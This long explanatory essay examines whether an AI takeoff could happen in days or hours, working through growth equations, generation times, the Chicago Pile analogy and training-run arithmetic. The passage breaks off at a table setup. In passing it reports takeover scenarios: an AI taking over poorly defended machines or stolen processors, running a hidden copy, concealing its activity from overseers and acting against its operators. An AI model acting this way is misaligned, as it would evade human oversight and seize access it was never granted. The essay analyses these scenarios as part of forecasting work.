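# Could an AI takeoff happen in days or hours? What it would require, and how fast an AI could act in the world

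## What a takeoff in days or hours means

A takeoff in artificial intelligence (AI) is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. Published guesses at how long this would take range from minutes to centuries, partly because people disagree about the technology and partly because they use the same words for different stretches of time. Some people at the short end of that range claim that a takeoff could be over in days or hours, and that the resulting system could then carry out a decisive plan almost as quickly.

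Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called parameters. During training, a computer runs the network on examples or practice problems and adjusts the parameters to improve the results. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a question or write a program. Training and inference both use compute, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) explains as shorthand for processing power, hardware and computational capacity. Engineers count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are elementary calculations such as multiplying two numbers.

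Developers can improve an AI system by training it with more compute, finding algorithms that do more with the same compute, or letting the finished model work longer on each problem. An AI able to do AI research could in principle do the same. It might also find an overhang, meaning unused hardware or unexploited improvements that it could use immediately.

All durations below are in wall-clock time, the time that people outside the machine experience. A program may get through a year's worth of reasoning in a few hours, but if it needs a part that takes days to arrive, it still has to wait.

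### Good's intelligence explosion

The argument for a takeoff goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. Good (1962) imagined engineers who could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby, and then, for a small percentage more in cost, one with that of the baby Newton. They would educate this machine, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger and more economical successor. Good expected an "explosive development in science" at that stage, with giant strides every month on pressing problems in fields such as medicine.

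I. J. Good gave the idea its lasting form in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He also thought it more probable than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Vinge (1993) quoted this forecast in *Technological Singularity*.

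The philosopher Toby Ord restates the argument in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) as a chain in which a first AI creates a second, the second creates a third, and so on, each better than the last at intellectual work, including AI research. He calls this recursive self-improvement, a term he uses broadly enough to cover cases where humans still do almost all the work.

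Good's premises imply that each machine can build a better one, but they don't specify how much better it will be or how long the building takes (the generation time). The chain of machines would stretch over decades at five years per generation, but could be over in an afternoon at five minutes per generation.

### Bostrom's classes and Yudkowsky's "weeks or hours"

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long it takes to get from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence. According to the reading guide *Superintelligence 6*, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom chose these classes based on what people could do in response. They could build institutions over decades, but if they had only hours, they would have to rely on whatever they had already prepared.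 Bostrom did not rule out a slow takeoff, but he urged readers to take a moderate or fast one seriously.

His model of the process is a single ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to that effort. If recalcitrance stays constant and the AI itself supplies the effort in proportion to its own intelligence *I*, then d*I*/d*t* = *mI* for some constant *m*, and intelligence grows exponentially, doubling about every 0.7/*m*. Intelligence would double every year if *m* were 0.7 per year, and every hour if *m* were 0.7 per hour. Recursion makes the growth exponential, but how long it takes depends on *m*, which has to be measured.

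The claim that a takeoff could happen in hours became widely known through a debate in late 2008 between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, later reprinted in their book. Hanson expected gradual change, like the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Yudkowsky expected a fast, local jump in capability, which he nicknamed "FOOM", and by "fast" he meant weeks or hours rather than years or decades. He thought the AI would then be able to quickly produce technologies that would take people decades to develop, probably including molecular nanotechnology.

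Yudkowsky (2008), in *Hard Takeoff*, argued that when a system's output feeds back into the process that improves it, growth should either slow to a stop or accelerate sharply. Only a finely tuned law of diminishing returns would keep growth moderate. He saw hardware as another reason to expect a fast takeoff. Hominid brains grew about fivefold in five million years, whereas a successful AI might spread onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes. Processors then ran at two billion cycles a second, while neurons fire perhaps a hundred times a second. He expected the sharpest break when an AI could do AI theory as human researchers do it.

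Yudkowsky also wrote in the same post that nobody could predict the trajectory quantitatively. A commenter named Phil objected that someone who cannot make quantitative predictions cannot claim that a takeoff might last an hour or a day but not six months. Yudkowsky answered that the range of possible speeds is enormous and human timescales are a "keyhole" within it, so an AI would most likely be either stuck or too fast for people to follow. Phil replied that the AI would begin tied to the human timescale, because people would do the early work, and would later still rely on the human economy to build its parts. This objection is strongest against the shortest durations, because a process that waits for people and factories moves at their pace during those steps, however fast the AI thinks in between. Much later, another reader pointed out that the growth constant can take any value, so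 there is no natural line between fast and slow, and asked why nobody had tried to estimate the constant.

Yudkowsky's argument did not depend on a takeoff within hours. *What I Think, If Not Why* (Yudkowsky, 2008) measures time in serial operations, the steps that a processor must perform one after another. A two-gigahertz processor performs about 10^15 of them in a week and about 10^19 in a century, and Yudkowsky regarded that whole range as a narrow window. He wrote that a takeoff of two years, about 10^17 operations, would "still carry the weight of the argument". Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one of those two years, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secret for two years is difficult but hardly unheard of.

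### Where the clock starts and stops

A two-year takeoff is moderate in Bostrom's scheme. *AI Takeoff*, an entry on LessWrong, the web forum where much of this discussion has taken place, would class it as soft, a term it uses for takeoffs lasting years or decades. The end points also differ. LessWrong's takeoff ends when the system is both superintelligent and capable enough to control the fate of civilization, and that extra condition may add a good deal of time.

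The length of a takeoff depends heavily on the start and end points chosen, as an example from the essayist Scott Alexander shows. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), he imagines an AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. In the year it climbs from 5 to 15, the only sign is a paper in a minor journal. In the year it climbs from 66 to 200, it transforms society, though the growth rate is the same. Measured from 0.1 to 200, the takeoff lasts about seven years. Measured from 66 to 200, it lasts one year, and from 190 to 200 it lasts 17 days.

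So a claim about days can be true of a smooth and fairly slow process if the speaker picks two nearby points on a steep stretch of it. In Alexander's description, Yudkowsky's 2008 position was that the process could take between a few hours and a few years, depending on where one started measuring. Alexander had earlier illustrated a hard takeoff with a machine that is as smart as a cow on January 1 and has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, by February 1. The machine starts well below human ability, so it must go from human to superhuman in less than a month.

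### Ability and effect

"Takeoff" can also refer either to growth in what AI systems can do (capability takeoff) or to growth in their effects on the world (impact takeoff). Sarma and colleagues make a similar distinction between technical capability, deployment and the transformation of society. (Language models did most of the drafting of their report, with the human researchers directing and fact-checking the work.) They cite a large 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The 69-year gap shows how much two people's forecasts of advanced AI can differ when they define it differently. It doesn't measure how long deployment takes, because rewording a question within one definition can shift the answers by ten or fifteen years.

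An AI's impact can grow more slowly than its capabilities, or more suddenly. Firms take years to reorganise around a new technology, regulators take time to decide, and workers resist being replaced, so an AI that could do most jobs might do few of them for a long time. But an AI acting against its operators' wishes would not wait for permission. Its effects might stay near zero while its abilities grew, then rise all at once.

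The dispute between Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano was largely about this. In a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano proposed a test based on world output, so that an observer could apply it without measuring intelligence. A takeoff is slow if output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. World output now grows at just under 3 per cent a year and doubles about every 25 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, and doubling in one year requires 100 per cent. Christiano predicted that the four-year doubling would come first. He reasoned that before anybody has incredibly powerful AI, somebody will have very powerful AI, which will also change the economy.

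Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) could not agree that the test captured the question. Yudkowsky accepted the prediction it would assign to him, that no four-year doubling would come first, if consuming the solar system within a few days counts as a doubling of output. But he objected to Christiano's picture of fast takeoff, in which growth accelerates from 3 per cent a year to 3,000 per cent without stopping at 30. On his view, economic statistics would never record a takeoff, because growth would stay near 5 per cent until everybody suddenly died. He said this would happen within "3 seconds", a figure he may have meant half-rhetorically.

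He expected output to stay flat for several reasons. Researchers could already design a vaccine in a day, he noted, and the rest of the delay was bureaucratic, so an AI that designed one in an hour would change little. He thought an AI that could hide 95 per cent of what it was doing would wait to act until it could hide everything. He also doubted that technology that is almost good enough produces almost the same results. A nearly critical nuclear pile could have existed an hour before the first critical one, he argued, without having a comparable effect.

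Yudkowsky's favourite precedent for a fast takeoff was the step from chimpanzees to humans, in which a modest change in brains had vast consequences. Christiano answered that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for technology or science, whereas AI companies constantly select their products for usefulness and would not leave such a large and easy gain unused for long. Alexander found that answer persuasive. He also calculated that if the 500 million years since the Cambrian correspond to the history of AI since 1955, the seven million years between chimpanzee and human correspond to about one year. He calls the comparison forced, but even at face value it does not support a takeoff in days.

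Christiano's test is therefore a good guide to how much warning the public would get, but a poor guide to how fast AI improves inside a laboratory. An AI could go from human level to far beyond it in a week without changing world output if nobody used it. Wide use of AI that never gets much past human ability could also double output in four years.

### Who holds the view

Yudkowsky is the only one of these writers who has said he expected a takeoff in weeks or hours, and he said in the same debate that his argument did not depend on the figure. He did not withdraw it in 2021, when he still spoke of one stage of AI preceding the next by perhaps two hours. But he gave no timetable for his fullest scenario, in which an AI rebuilds itself over several generations and then runs a hidden copy on stolen processors. Bostrom defined a class of takeoff that includes minutes and argued for preparing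 for it, but that is not a forecast. Good wrote of months. Christiano, a gradualist, still gave about a one-in-three chance to a fast takeoff, but a takeoff that counts as fast by his four-year test can last many months.

The essay *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* calls a rise from clearly subhuman to obviously superhuman ability in days or hours "simply absurd". It argues that scientific and engineering projects do not work on such timescales, though it allows that this might change to some degree in future. The objection is sound for past projects, but it does not settle the matter, because human researchers carried out all of them and the dispute is about what happens when humans no longer do the work.

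### How large a speed-up it would take

Suppose that getting from human-level AI to AI far beyond that level would take ten years at the current pace of human researchers. The table shows how much faster the work would have to go to fit into shorter periods, and how long a single step that now takes 90 days would take at that speed.

| Ten years of progress in | Speed-up | A 90-day step would have to take |
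|---|---|---|
| one year | 10 | 9 days |
| one month | 120 | 18 hours |
| one week | about 520 | about 4 hours |
| one day | about 3,650 | about 36 minutes |
| one hour | about 88,000 | about 90 seconds |

The ten-year gap is an assumption. If the gap were worth only one year of progress, every speed-up in the table would be a tenth as large, and a takeoff in a day would need a 365-fold speed-up. A clever enough system might also skip steps that human researchers had to take, or find a large overhang and use it at once. Yudkowsky's case depends heavily on such possibilities.

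The table also assumes that every part of the work speeds up equally. If 1 per cent of the ten years' work had to continue at its present pace, that part alone would take more than five weeks. A takeoff in one hour also needs a speed-up nearly 9,000 times greater than a takeoff in one year, so evidence that AI could compress a decade of research into a year would do little to support the claim about hours.

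This raises two separate questions. The first is how fast AI systems could improve, which depends on how long it takes to get from one AI to a better one and how much better each new one is. The second is how fast an improved system could get things done through computers, people and physical matter, however quickly it was developed.

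## How long one round of self-improvement takes

The constant in Bostrom's model decides whether intelligence doubles every year or every hour, and nothing in the model fixes its value. More recent work uses a more flexible equation, in which the speed of progress depends on a power of the AI's ability:

d*A*/d*t* = *kA^r*

Here *A* is a measure of the AI's ability, *t* is time, and d*A*/d*t* is the rate at which ability grows. The constant *k* sets the pace. The exponent *r* sets the returns, so doubling the AI's ability makes its progress 2^*r* times as fast. If *r* is 1, ability grows exponentially, as in Bostrom's version. If *r* is between 0 and 1, growth is slower than exponential. If *r* is above 1, the growth curve becomes vertical at a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity.

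To see why, measure ability in multiples of its starting value, so that *A* = 1 at the start. Dividing both sides by *A^r* and adding up over time gives, for *r* above 1:

1 − 1/*A*^(*r* − 1) = (*r* − 1)*kt*

As *A* grows without limit, the fraction on the left shrinks to zero, so *A* reaches infinity at *t* = 1/((*r* − 1)*k*). With *r* = 2, this takes one year if the initial growth rate is 100 per cent a year, and one day if it is 100 per cent a day. The equation therefore allows a takeoff in a day, but with *r* = 2 the AI must already be improving at about 100 per cent a day at *t* = 0.

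In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects ability to become infinite. The usual view is that the equation could fit well for a while, perhaps over many orders of magnitude, and would then stop fitting as the AI approached some limit.

### When AI supplies the researchers

The exponent *r* can be broken down into parts that economists have studied. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed this equation for the growth of technology:

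d*A*/d*t* = *δ* × *L*^*λ* × *A*^(1 − *β*)

*L* is the number of researchers and *δ* (delta) is each researcher's productivity. The exponent *λ* (lambda) is at most 1. If it is below 1, doubling the number of people working at once less than doubles progress, because they get in each other's way. The exponent *β* (beta) is above 0, which means ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. With a fixed number of researchers, growth in this model is slower than exponential.

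Now suppose that AI systems do all the research, and let *A* stand for their efficiency, meaning how much research labour they get out of each unit of compute. The number of researchers is then compute times efficiency, or *L* = *CA*. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives:

d*A*/d*t* = *δ* × *C*^*λ* × *A*^(1 + *λ* − *β*)

If compute stays constant, this becomes the first equation, with *r* = 1 + *λ* − *β*. Progress accelerates towards a singularity if *λ* is larger than *β*, meaning the extra researchers more than make up for the growing difficulty of the problems. If *λ* is 0.8 and *β* is 0.5, for example, *r* is 1.3. Each doubling of efficiency then takes about 81 per cent as long as the one before, and the infinite series of doublings takes 5.3 times as long as the first. That is 5.3 years if the first doubling takes a year, or 5.3 days if it takes a day.

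Ord points out that this models an explosion of labour, in which the same hardware runs more and more researchers, but not growth in intelligence. He regards it as a rough lower bound, because an AI could also work on making itself smarter.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models progress in both capability, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, the research output per unit of compute on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit overall progress. A fixed stock of compute is spread over more tasks if only capability improves. Tadepalli models the two separately because many weak researchers can't replace a strong one. *Hard Takeoff* makes a similar point about brains, noting that four chimpanzees do not add up to one human.

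Tadepalli estimates separate returns for efficiency and capability. The return is the number of times that efficiency, or the limit that capability places on research, doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. These returns differ from *r*, but the threshold is also 1, and progress accelerates only if both are above it. The estimates are 1.07 for efficiency (95 per cent interval 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (0.60 to 8.22). Self-sustaining acceleration occurred in 49 per cent of simulated cases. The model leaves out delays from training and experiments.

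Even if the returns are above 1, progress may accelerate only slightly. With returns of 1.07, each doubling of cumulative research would eventually raise the growth rate by only about 5 per cent, so it would take about 14 such doublings to double the growth rate. With returns of 2.52, each doubling would nearly triple the growth rate. An intelligence explosion in Tadepalli's sense could therefore be gradual or abrupt, and we cannot determine which from the current evidence.

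### Improvement comes in rounds

These equations treat improvement as continuous, with every gain feeding back into research instantly. Ord objects that real feedback takes time. An AI that invents a better training method gets no smarter until someone, or the AI itself, uses that method to train a model. The generation time is how long one round of this loop takes.

Ord compares self-improvement to a microphone too close to a loudspeaker. The sound gets louder in steps, because it must travel from the loudspeaker back to the microphone before each increase. At 30 metres, each step would last about a tenth of a second, which is short enough to ignore for most purposes. In AI, the steps can last months or years.

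If *A*ₙ is the AI's ability after *n* rounds and *f*(*A*ₙ) is the gain from the next one, then:

*A*ₙ₊₁ = *A*ₙ + *f*(*A*ₙ)

Suppose the gain is the square of the AI's current ability. In the continuous equation, this means *r* = 2, and ability reaches infinity in a finite time. If improvement comes in rounds instead, ability starting from 1 grows to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than 3 million, but it is still finite after any finite number of rounds. The speed of this growth depends on the generation time, so these five rounds take 500 days at 100 days each, or five hours at one hour each.

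Ord then lets the generation time vary and proves a theorem about when growth in rounds can reach infinity by a finite date. It requires two things:

- The durations of all the rounds must add up to a finite total. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher known for paradoxes about fitting infinitely many steps into a finite time.
- The gains must add up to more than any finite amount.

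If the durations of the rounds add up to a finite total, infinitely many rounds finish by a certain date. If the total gain from those rounds also has no limit, ability passes every finite level before that date. Both conditions are necessary. Rounds lasting 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on meet the first condition because they add up to two years, but rounds lasting 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on don't, because their total eventually exceeds any number.

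So a singularity requires the generation time to fall towards zero fast enough. Ord thinks it very unlikely that this can happen. He concludes that growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite is the normal case, though the continuous equations make it look rare.

### Fast growth does not need a singularity

Whether growth would reach infinity is a poor guide to how fast it is, as two of Ord's examples show if we measure their rounds in days. In the first, the rounds last 1 day, 1/2 day, 1/3 day and so on, and each round multiplies ability *A* by 2^*A*. This never reaches a singularity, because the durations add up to infinity. But if ability starts at 1, it reaches 2, 8 and 2,048 in the first three rounds, and after the fourth, about two days in, it has more than 600 digits. In the second example, the rounds shrink very slightly faster, and they add only 1, 1/2, 1/3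 and so on to ability. Ability about triples in the first four rounds, and it reaches a singularity after about 100 days.

Ord also considers an AI whose ability grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after. If the pattern continues, ability is proportional to e^(0.05*t*²), with *t* in months, which never becomes infinite. Ability would still grow more than a thousandfold in the first year, but it would take about 58 years to reach the point where it could grow a thousandfold within three days. Accelerating growth can therefore be extremely fast by the standards of human institutions and still be far too slow for a takeoff in days.

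Progress doesn't have to accelerate to be dangerous, either. Ord considers an AI that makes research ten times faster but never speeds it up further. The world would get a decade of progress every year, and safety research and regulation would have a tenth of the usual time to keep up.

### Solomonoff's and Moravec's shrinking rounds

In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a takeoff in which each round is shorter than the last. For decades computing speeds had doubled at a steady rate, a version of Moore's law. Solomonoff imagined that AI systems had taken over the research behind this trend. Each doubling of computer speed would then double the speed of the researchers and halve the time to the next doubling. If the first doubling took two years, the next would take one year and the one after that half a year. The infinite series of doublings would take four years in total.

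The first ten doublings take up nearly all of that time and make computers about a thousand times faster. Only about 34 hours then remain, and the eleventh doubling takes 17 of them. An observer who started timing after the tenth doubling would see a takeoff in about a day and a half, although the process had already been running for nearly four years.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist, showed in 1999 and 2003 that infinitely many rounds can fit in a finite time even if the computers improve more slowly than exponentially. If the *n*th generation of machines is *n*² times as fast as the first, all the rounds together take about 1.6 times as long as the first round. If it is only *n* times as fast, the total time has no limit. Speed has to grow slightly faster than *n* log *n* for the total to be finite.

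In both models, only research takes time. Ord notes that Moore's law has needed more and more researchers and capital, that physics limits how far it can go, and that practical constraints limit how quickly anyone can produce a new generation of chips. Solomonoff's eleventh doubling would require designing, manufacturing and installing new hardware in 17 hours.

It is also uncertain how much faster engineers can design computers when they have faster computers to work with. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky asked how much longer Intel's engineers would take to develop the next generation of chips if they had to work with computers from 1998. He also asked how much time they would save if they received computers from 2018 in sealed boxes that revealed nothing about how they worked. He said he couldn't answer because he didn't work at Intel. In Solomonoff's model, the researchers are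 themselves programs, so doubling the machines' speed halves the time for the whole round. As long as people do the designing, faster machines can shorten only the part of the work that computers do.

### What happens when rounds stop getting shorter

If there is a minimum generation time, the growth rate has a maximum too, as long as each round improves the AI by the same proportion. Ord thinks an intelligence explosion might then go through these phases:

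1. Human researchers do all the work, and ability grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work and rounds get shorter, so growth is faster than exponential.
3. Rounds reach their minimum length. Ability grows exponentially again, but at a machine pace.
4. Ability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

Ord thinks growth could stop long before it reaches the limits of intelligence itself. The best possible silicon chip and the best possible neural network may each fall far short of what physics allows. The training data may also lack information the AI would need in some fields.

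The speed of the third phase depends on both the minimum generation time and the gain per round. The doubling time is the generation time divided by log₂ of the factor by which ability grows each round. For example, a loop that doubles ability every second has the same doubling time as one that quadruples it every two seconds.

The second phase could be slow even if the third were fast. Ord's example of a regular decline is for each round to be 10 per cent shorter than the last. If the first round lasts 90 days, rounds shrink to 7.2 hours after 54 rounds, which take almost two and a half years. If each round also doubles the AI's ability, the first ten rounds take about 19 months and increase that ability a thousandfold, but the tenth still lasts 35 days. The AI could therefore far exceed human ability long before a round took only hours.

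If the first round takes 90 days and each later round takes half as long as the one before, ten rounds take about 180 days, and the last one takes just over four hours. However fast the later rounds are, the total can't be shorter than the first round. A takeoff from human level can therefore last a few days only if the round that begins at human level takes no longer than that.

### Ten rounds in three days

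Suppose a takeoff means a thousandfold improvement in the AI's ability, or about ten doublings. If each round doubles that ability and all rounds are equally long, each round can last 7.2 hours in a three-day takeoff, or 72 minutes in a twelve-hour one. The table shows how the time allowed per round changes with the gain per round, and how long the takeoff would last if each round took 30 days.

| Gain per round | Rounds needed | Time per round for a takeoff in three days | Time per round for a takeoff in twelve hours | Length of takeoff with 30-day rounds |
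|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 694 | 6 minutes | 1 minute | 57 years |
| 10% | about 73 | 59 minutes | 10 minutes | 6 years |
| 50% | about 17 | 4 hours 14 minutes | 42 minutes | 17 months |
| 100% (doubling) | 10 | 7.2 hours | 72 minutes | 10 months |
| tenfold | 3 | 24 hours | 4 hours | 3 months |
| thousandfold | 1 | 3 days | 12 hours | 1 month |

Each round requires having an idea for a better AI, testing the idea, building the new system and checking that it works. An AI that thinks very fast can shorten the first step more easily than the others.

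When each round is shorter than the one before, the early rounds can take longer, but the later ones must be faster. If ten rounds have to fit into three days and each takes half as long as the previous one, the first can last 36 hours, but the last has to finish in about four minutes.

The most favourable case for a very fast takeoff is a very large gain in a single round. An AI that found a way to make its successor a thousand times better would need only one round, which might take hours if it required only software changes. This depends on a single enormous improvement that human researchers had missed.

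The thousandfold figure depends on how one measures ability. Ord notes that chess programs improve roughly linearly on the standard Elo scale, but exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. A measure of reliability such as the average time between mistakes can even go to infinity without anything remarkable happening, because the system has simply stopped making mistakes on that kind of task. A thousandfold gain in efficiency also differs from a thousandfold gain in intelligence. It might take an AI far beyond human ability, or it might only be equivalent to having a thousand times as many researchers of the same quality.

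### Which loops are fast enough

AI can improve AI in several ways, and Ord shows that some take far longer than others. An AI could take only seconds to redesign its scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work. Improving pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast amount of data, takes months. Developing a successor to extreme-ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the most advanced chips, could take decades. AI could also design better chips for existing factories or fine-tune a finished model with a little extra training.

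Only the shortest of these loops fit into a takeoff of days or hours, and Ord argues that they would soon run out of gains. An AI that keeps rewriting its scaffold while the model inside stays the same may find some improvements, but each one leaves less to improve. The essay *Why AI may not foom* gives the example of a program that is already 25 per cent efficient, which can double its efficiency only twice. If each doubling took a minute, growth would end after two minutes.

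A new model would create more room for improvement, and the short loops could start again. But the AI would then have to wait for the next model to be trained, so this slower loop would set the pace. Tom Davidson models the effect of retraining in *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) and finds that it slows an explosion without preventing it. If initial training runs take 30 days, the explosion in his model lasts more than seven months unless one chooses very extreme parameter values.

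In 2008, luzr, a commenter on *Hard Takeoff*, raised a related objection. luzr expected an AI's code to be short and already well optimised, and most of its mind to consist of a vast number of learned connections. Such an AI might gain little from rewriting its code, and might not understand its network well enough to reorganise it. Current neural networks fit this description closely. Their developers improve them mainly by training, which takes longer than editing a program. As luzr acknowledged, the objection does not rule out a hard takeoff, because the AI could still build a better successor.

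Ord's argument is persuasive for a scaffold around a fixed model, but less certain for loops between that and pretraining, such as fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changes the model itself and can be much faster than pretraining. If it could take an AI from human ability to far beyond it, a takeoff in days could happen without a new pretraining run. Ord's conclusion depends on each loop providing only a small improvement before it runs out, but he doesn't estimate how much each could provide.

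### Yudkowsky's case for a sudden change

Yudkowsky's argument in *Hard Takeoff* does not depend on any particular self-improvement loop. He compares ordinary research to a bond that pays a fixed amount every year, and self-improvement to using the payments to buy more bonds. Moore's law was exponential while human engineers, whose intelligence stayed constant, did the research. Yudkowsky thought it would be very odd if the curve kept the same shape once the computers being improved did the research.

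He also describes how a slowly improving AI might suddenly speed up. For example, an AI on a thousand processors might need fifty years to make its planned improvements, but then obtain ten thousand times as much computing power by taking over poorly defended machines or renting them. Yudkowsky allows that this might make it only ten times faster at improving itself, in which case the work would still take five years. To finish in three days, the AI would have to work about 6,000 times faster. If every tenfold gain in speed requires ten thousand times as much hardware, it would need about 10^15 times as much as it started with.

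But Yudkowsky then argues that once the AI runs on more hardware, each improvement to its code applies to all of that hardware, so it is more likely to lead to another improvement. He compares this to adding uranium to a nuclear pile. The uranium behaves as before, but each neutron is more likely to cause another fission, and eventually the reaction sustains itself. Extra hardware could likewise turn an AI whose improvements were petering out into one whose improvements kept multiplying.

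Gradual automation makes such a sudden change less likely. When AI systems first contribute as much to AI research as people do, research goes only about twice as fast as it would with people alone, and people have already seen it speed up. A sudden start requires that an AI contribute very little until it gains some key ability. Yudkowsky suggested that this ability was an understanding of AI theory, which he thought an AI would gain only when it was close to human ability in general.

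### What the 1942 reactor can show

Yudkowsky's best-known comparison is with Chicago Pile-1, the first reactor to sustain a nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team built from layers of uranium and graphite. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The multiplication factor is the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. The reaction dies away if this factor is below 1 and grows exponentially if it is above 1. Fermi calculated that the factor would pass 1 between the 56th and 57th layers. In a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky took this as a sign that an AI might make a huge jump in intelligence after crossing a similar threshold.

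According to *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Fermi brought the pile's neutron multiplication factor to 1.0006 on 2 December 1942. The radioactivity doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, rising about 16,000-fold, before he shut the reactor down. If the factor had been another 0.65 per cent higher, the pile would have become "prompt critical" and the reaction would have grown far faster.

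The reaction grew slowly because a small fraction of the neutrons emerge late, some of them many seconds after the fission that leads to them. When each generation multiplies the reaction by 1.0006, a doubling takes about 1,155 generations. The doubling took two minutes, so the average generation lasted about a tenth of a second, and the late neutrons account for most of that time. Beyond prompt criticality, the immediate neutrons can sustain the reaction by themselves, so the late ones no longer limit its speed. If each generation took a thousandth of a second, the same factor would double the radioactivity in just over one second.

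The reactor illustrates Ord's point about generation time. Crossing the first threshold made the reaction grow, but prompt criticality is so much faster mainly because each generation is shorter. The number of generations per doubling also matters. If each round of AI improvement took 30 days and multiplied ability by 1.0006, ability would take 95 years to double.

The comparison also suggests that a takeoff in hours would require an AI to be "prompt critical", meaning that its short research loops could sustain growth on their own. Short loops, such as rewriting a scaffold, correspond to the immediate neutrons, and slow ones, such as pretraining, correspond to the late neutrons. If Ord is right that the short loops soon stop producing gains, growth can go only as fast as the slow loops allow, however large the total gain. Pesce (2026) argues in *Delayed Neutrons* that people can govern self-improving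 AI only because such delays slow it to a pace at which institutions can act, and warns that the delays are shrinking.

The comparison is weaker in other respects. In a pile, the arrangement of the uranium sets the multiplication factor, and at low power the growing number of neutrons hardly affects it. In the growth equation for AI, ability both grows and determines how fast it grows. The factor for AI can rise as the AI gets smarter or fall as ideas get harder to find, so crossing the threshold once does not guarantee that growth will continue. Fire may be a closer parallel, because its heat both results from the burning and keeps it going.

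The growth equation's threshold is also much less sharp than the reactor's. An AI that initially improves at 100 per cent a year would take 8.3 years to improve a thousandfold with *r* at 0.95, 6.9 years with *r* at 1 and 5.8 years with *r* at 1.05. Only the last case leads to a singularity, but the three are hard to tell apart over this range. A threshold as sharp as the reactor's would need a different mechanism, in which each improvement leads to a certain number of others. If that number is 0.9 on average, one initial improvement leads to about ten in total. If it is above 1, the chain can continue until something else stops it. Nobody has measured this number for AI research.

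Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, also warns against concluding that AI will advance as abruptly as nuclear weapons did. In 1940 no explosive was twice as effective as TNT, and by 1945 the best was 4,500 times as effective. That jump came from moving from chemical to nuclear energy, with nothing in between, and Grace sees no obvious equivalent in AI. Yudkowsky's comparison concerns the behaviour of a single nuclear pile, which explains very little of the jump.

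Yudkowsky and Soares have a good answer to the common objection that every self-reinforcing process eventually reaches a limit. They write that a bullet's speed also has a limit, but the bullet can still pierce skin. The growth of AI could stop far above human ability. Whether a takeoff could happen in days, though, depends less on where that limit is than on how long each round of self-improvement takes. Fermi could predict the reactor's behaviour because he understood the physics that set both the multiplication factor and the delays. For AI, the best estimate of the returns could fall on either side of the threshold, and the delays depend on how quickly developers can train and test new models.

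## What training and experiments allow in a day

The length of a training run depends on how many calculations it needs and how quickly the hardware can do them. Chips rarely work at their advertised peak speed, because they spend part of the time waiting for data. Utilisation is the share of the peak that goes into useful work. A run therefore takes:

training time = FLOP needed / (number of chips × peak speed × utilisation)

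### How long one run takes

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing power behind AI, estimates the largest known training run at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. It produced Grok 4, which xAI (now SpaceXAI) released in July 2025. xAI used its Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, which by Epoch AI's count reached the equivalent of 200,000 H100s in February 2025. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that peaks at about 10^15 FLOP per second. At 40 per cent utilisation, the calculation is:

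- 200,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 8 × 10^19 FLOP per second
- 8 × 10^19 × 86,400 seconds = about 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP per day
- 5 × 10^26 / (6.9 × 10^24) = about 72 days

To finish in one day, xAI would have needed 72 times as much hardware, a training method 72 times as efficient, or some combination of the two. To finish in one hour, it would have needed a roughly 1,700-fold gain.

Epoch AI also estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, or 51 days on 200,000 chips. Its estimates rely on xAI's public statements, which are often vague, so the true figure could be quite different. A utilisation of 40 per cent may also be too high. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumed 15 to 35 per cent for pretraining on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections. At 20 per cent, the 72-day run would take 145 days.

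Clusters have grown since then. By late 2026 the largest was Colossus 2, which Epoch AI estimates at 1.475 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five leading developers at the end of 2025 that total about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. The table shows the same calculation for Colossus 2 and for the five developers combined, again at 40 per cent utilisation.

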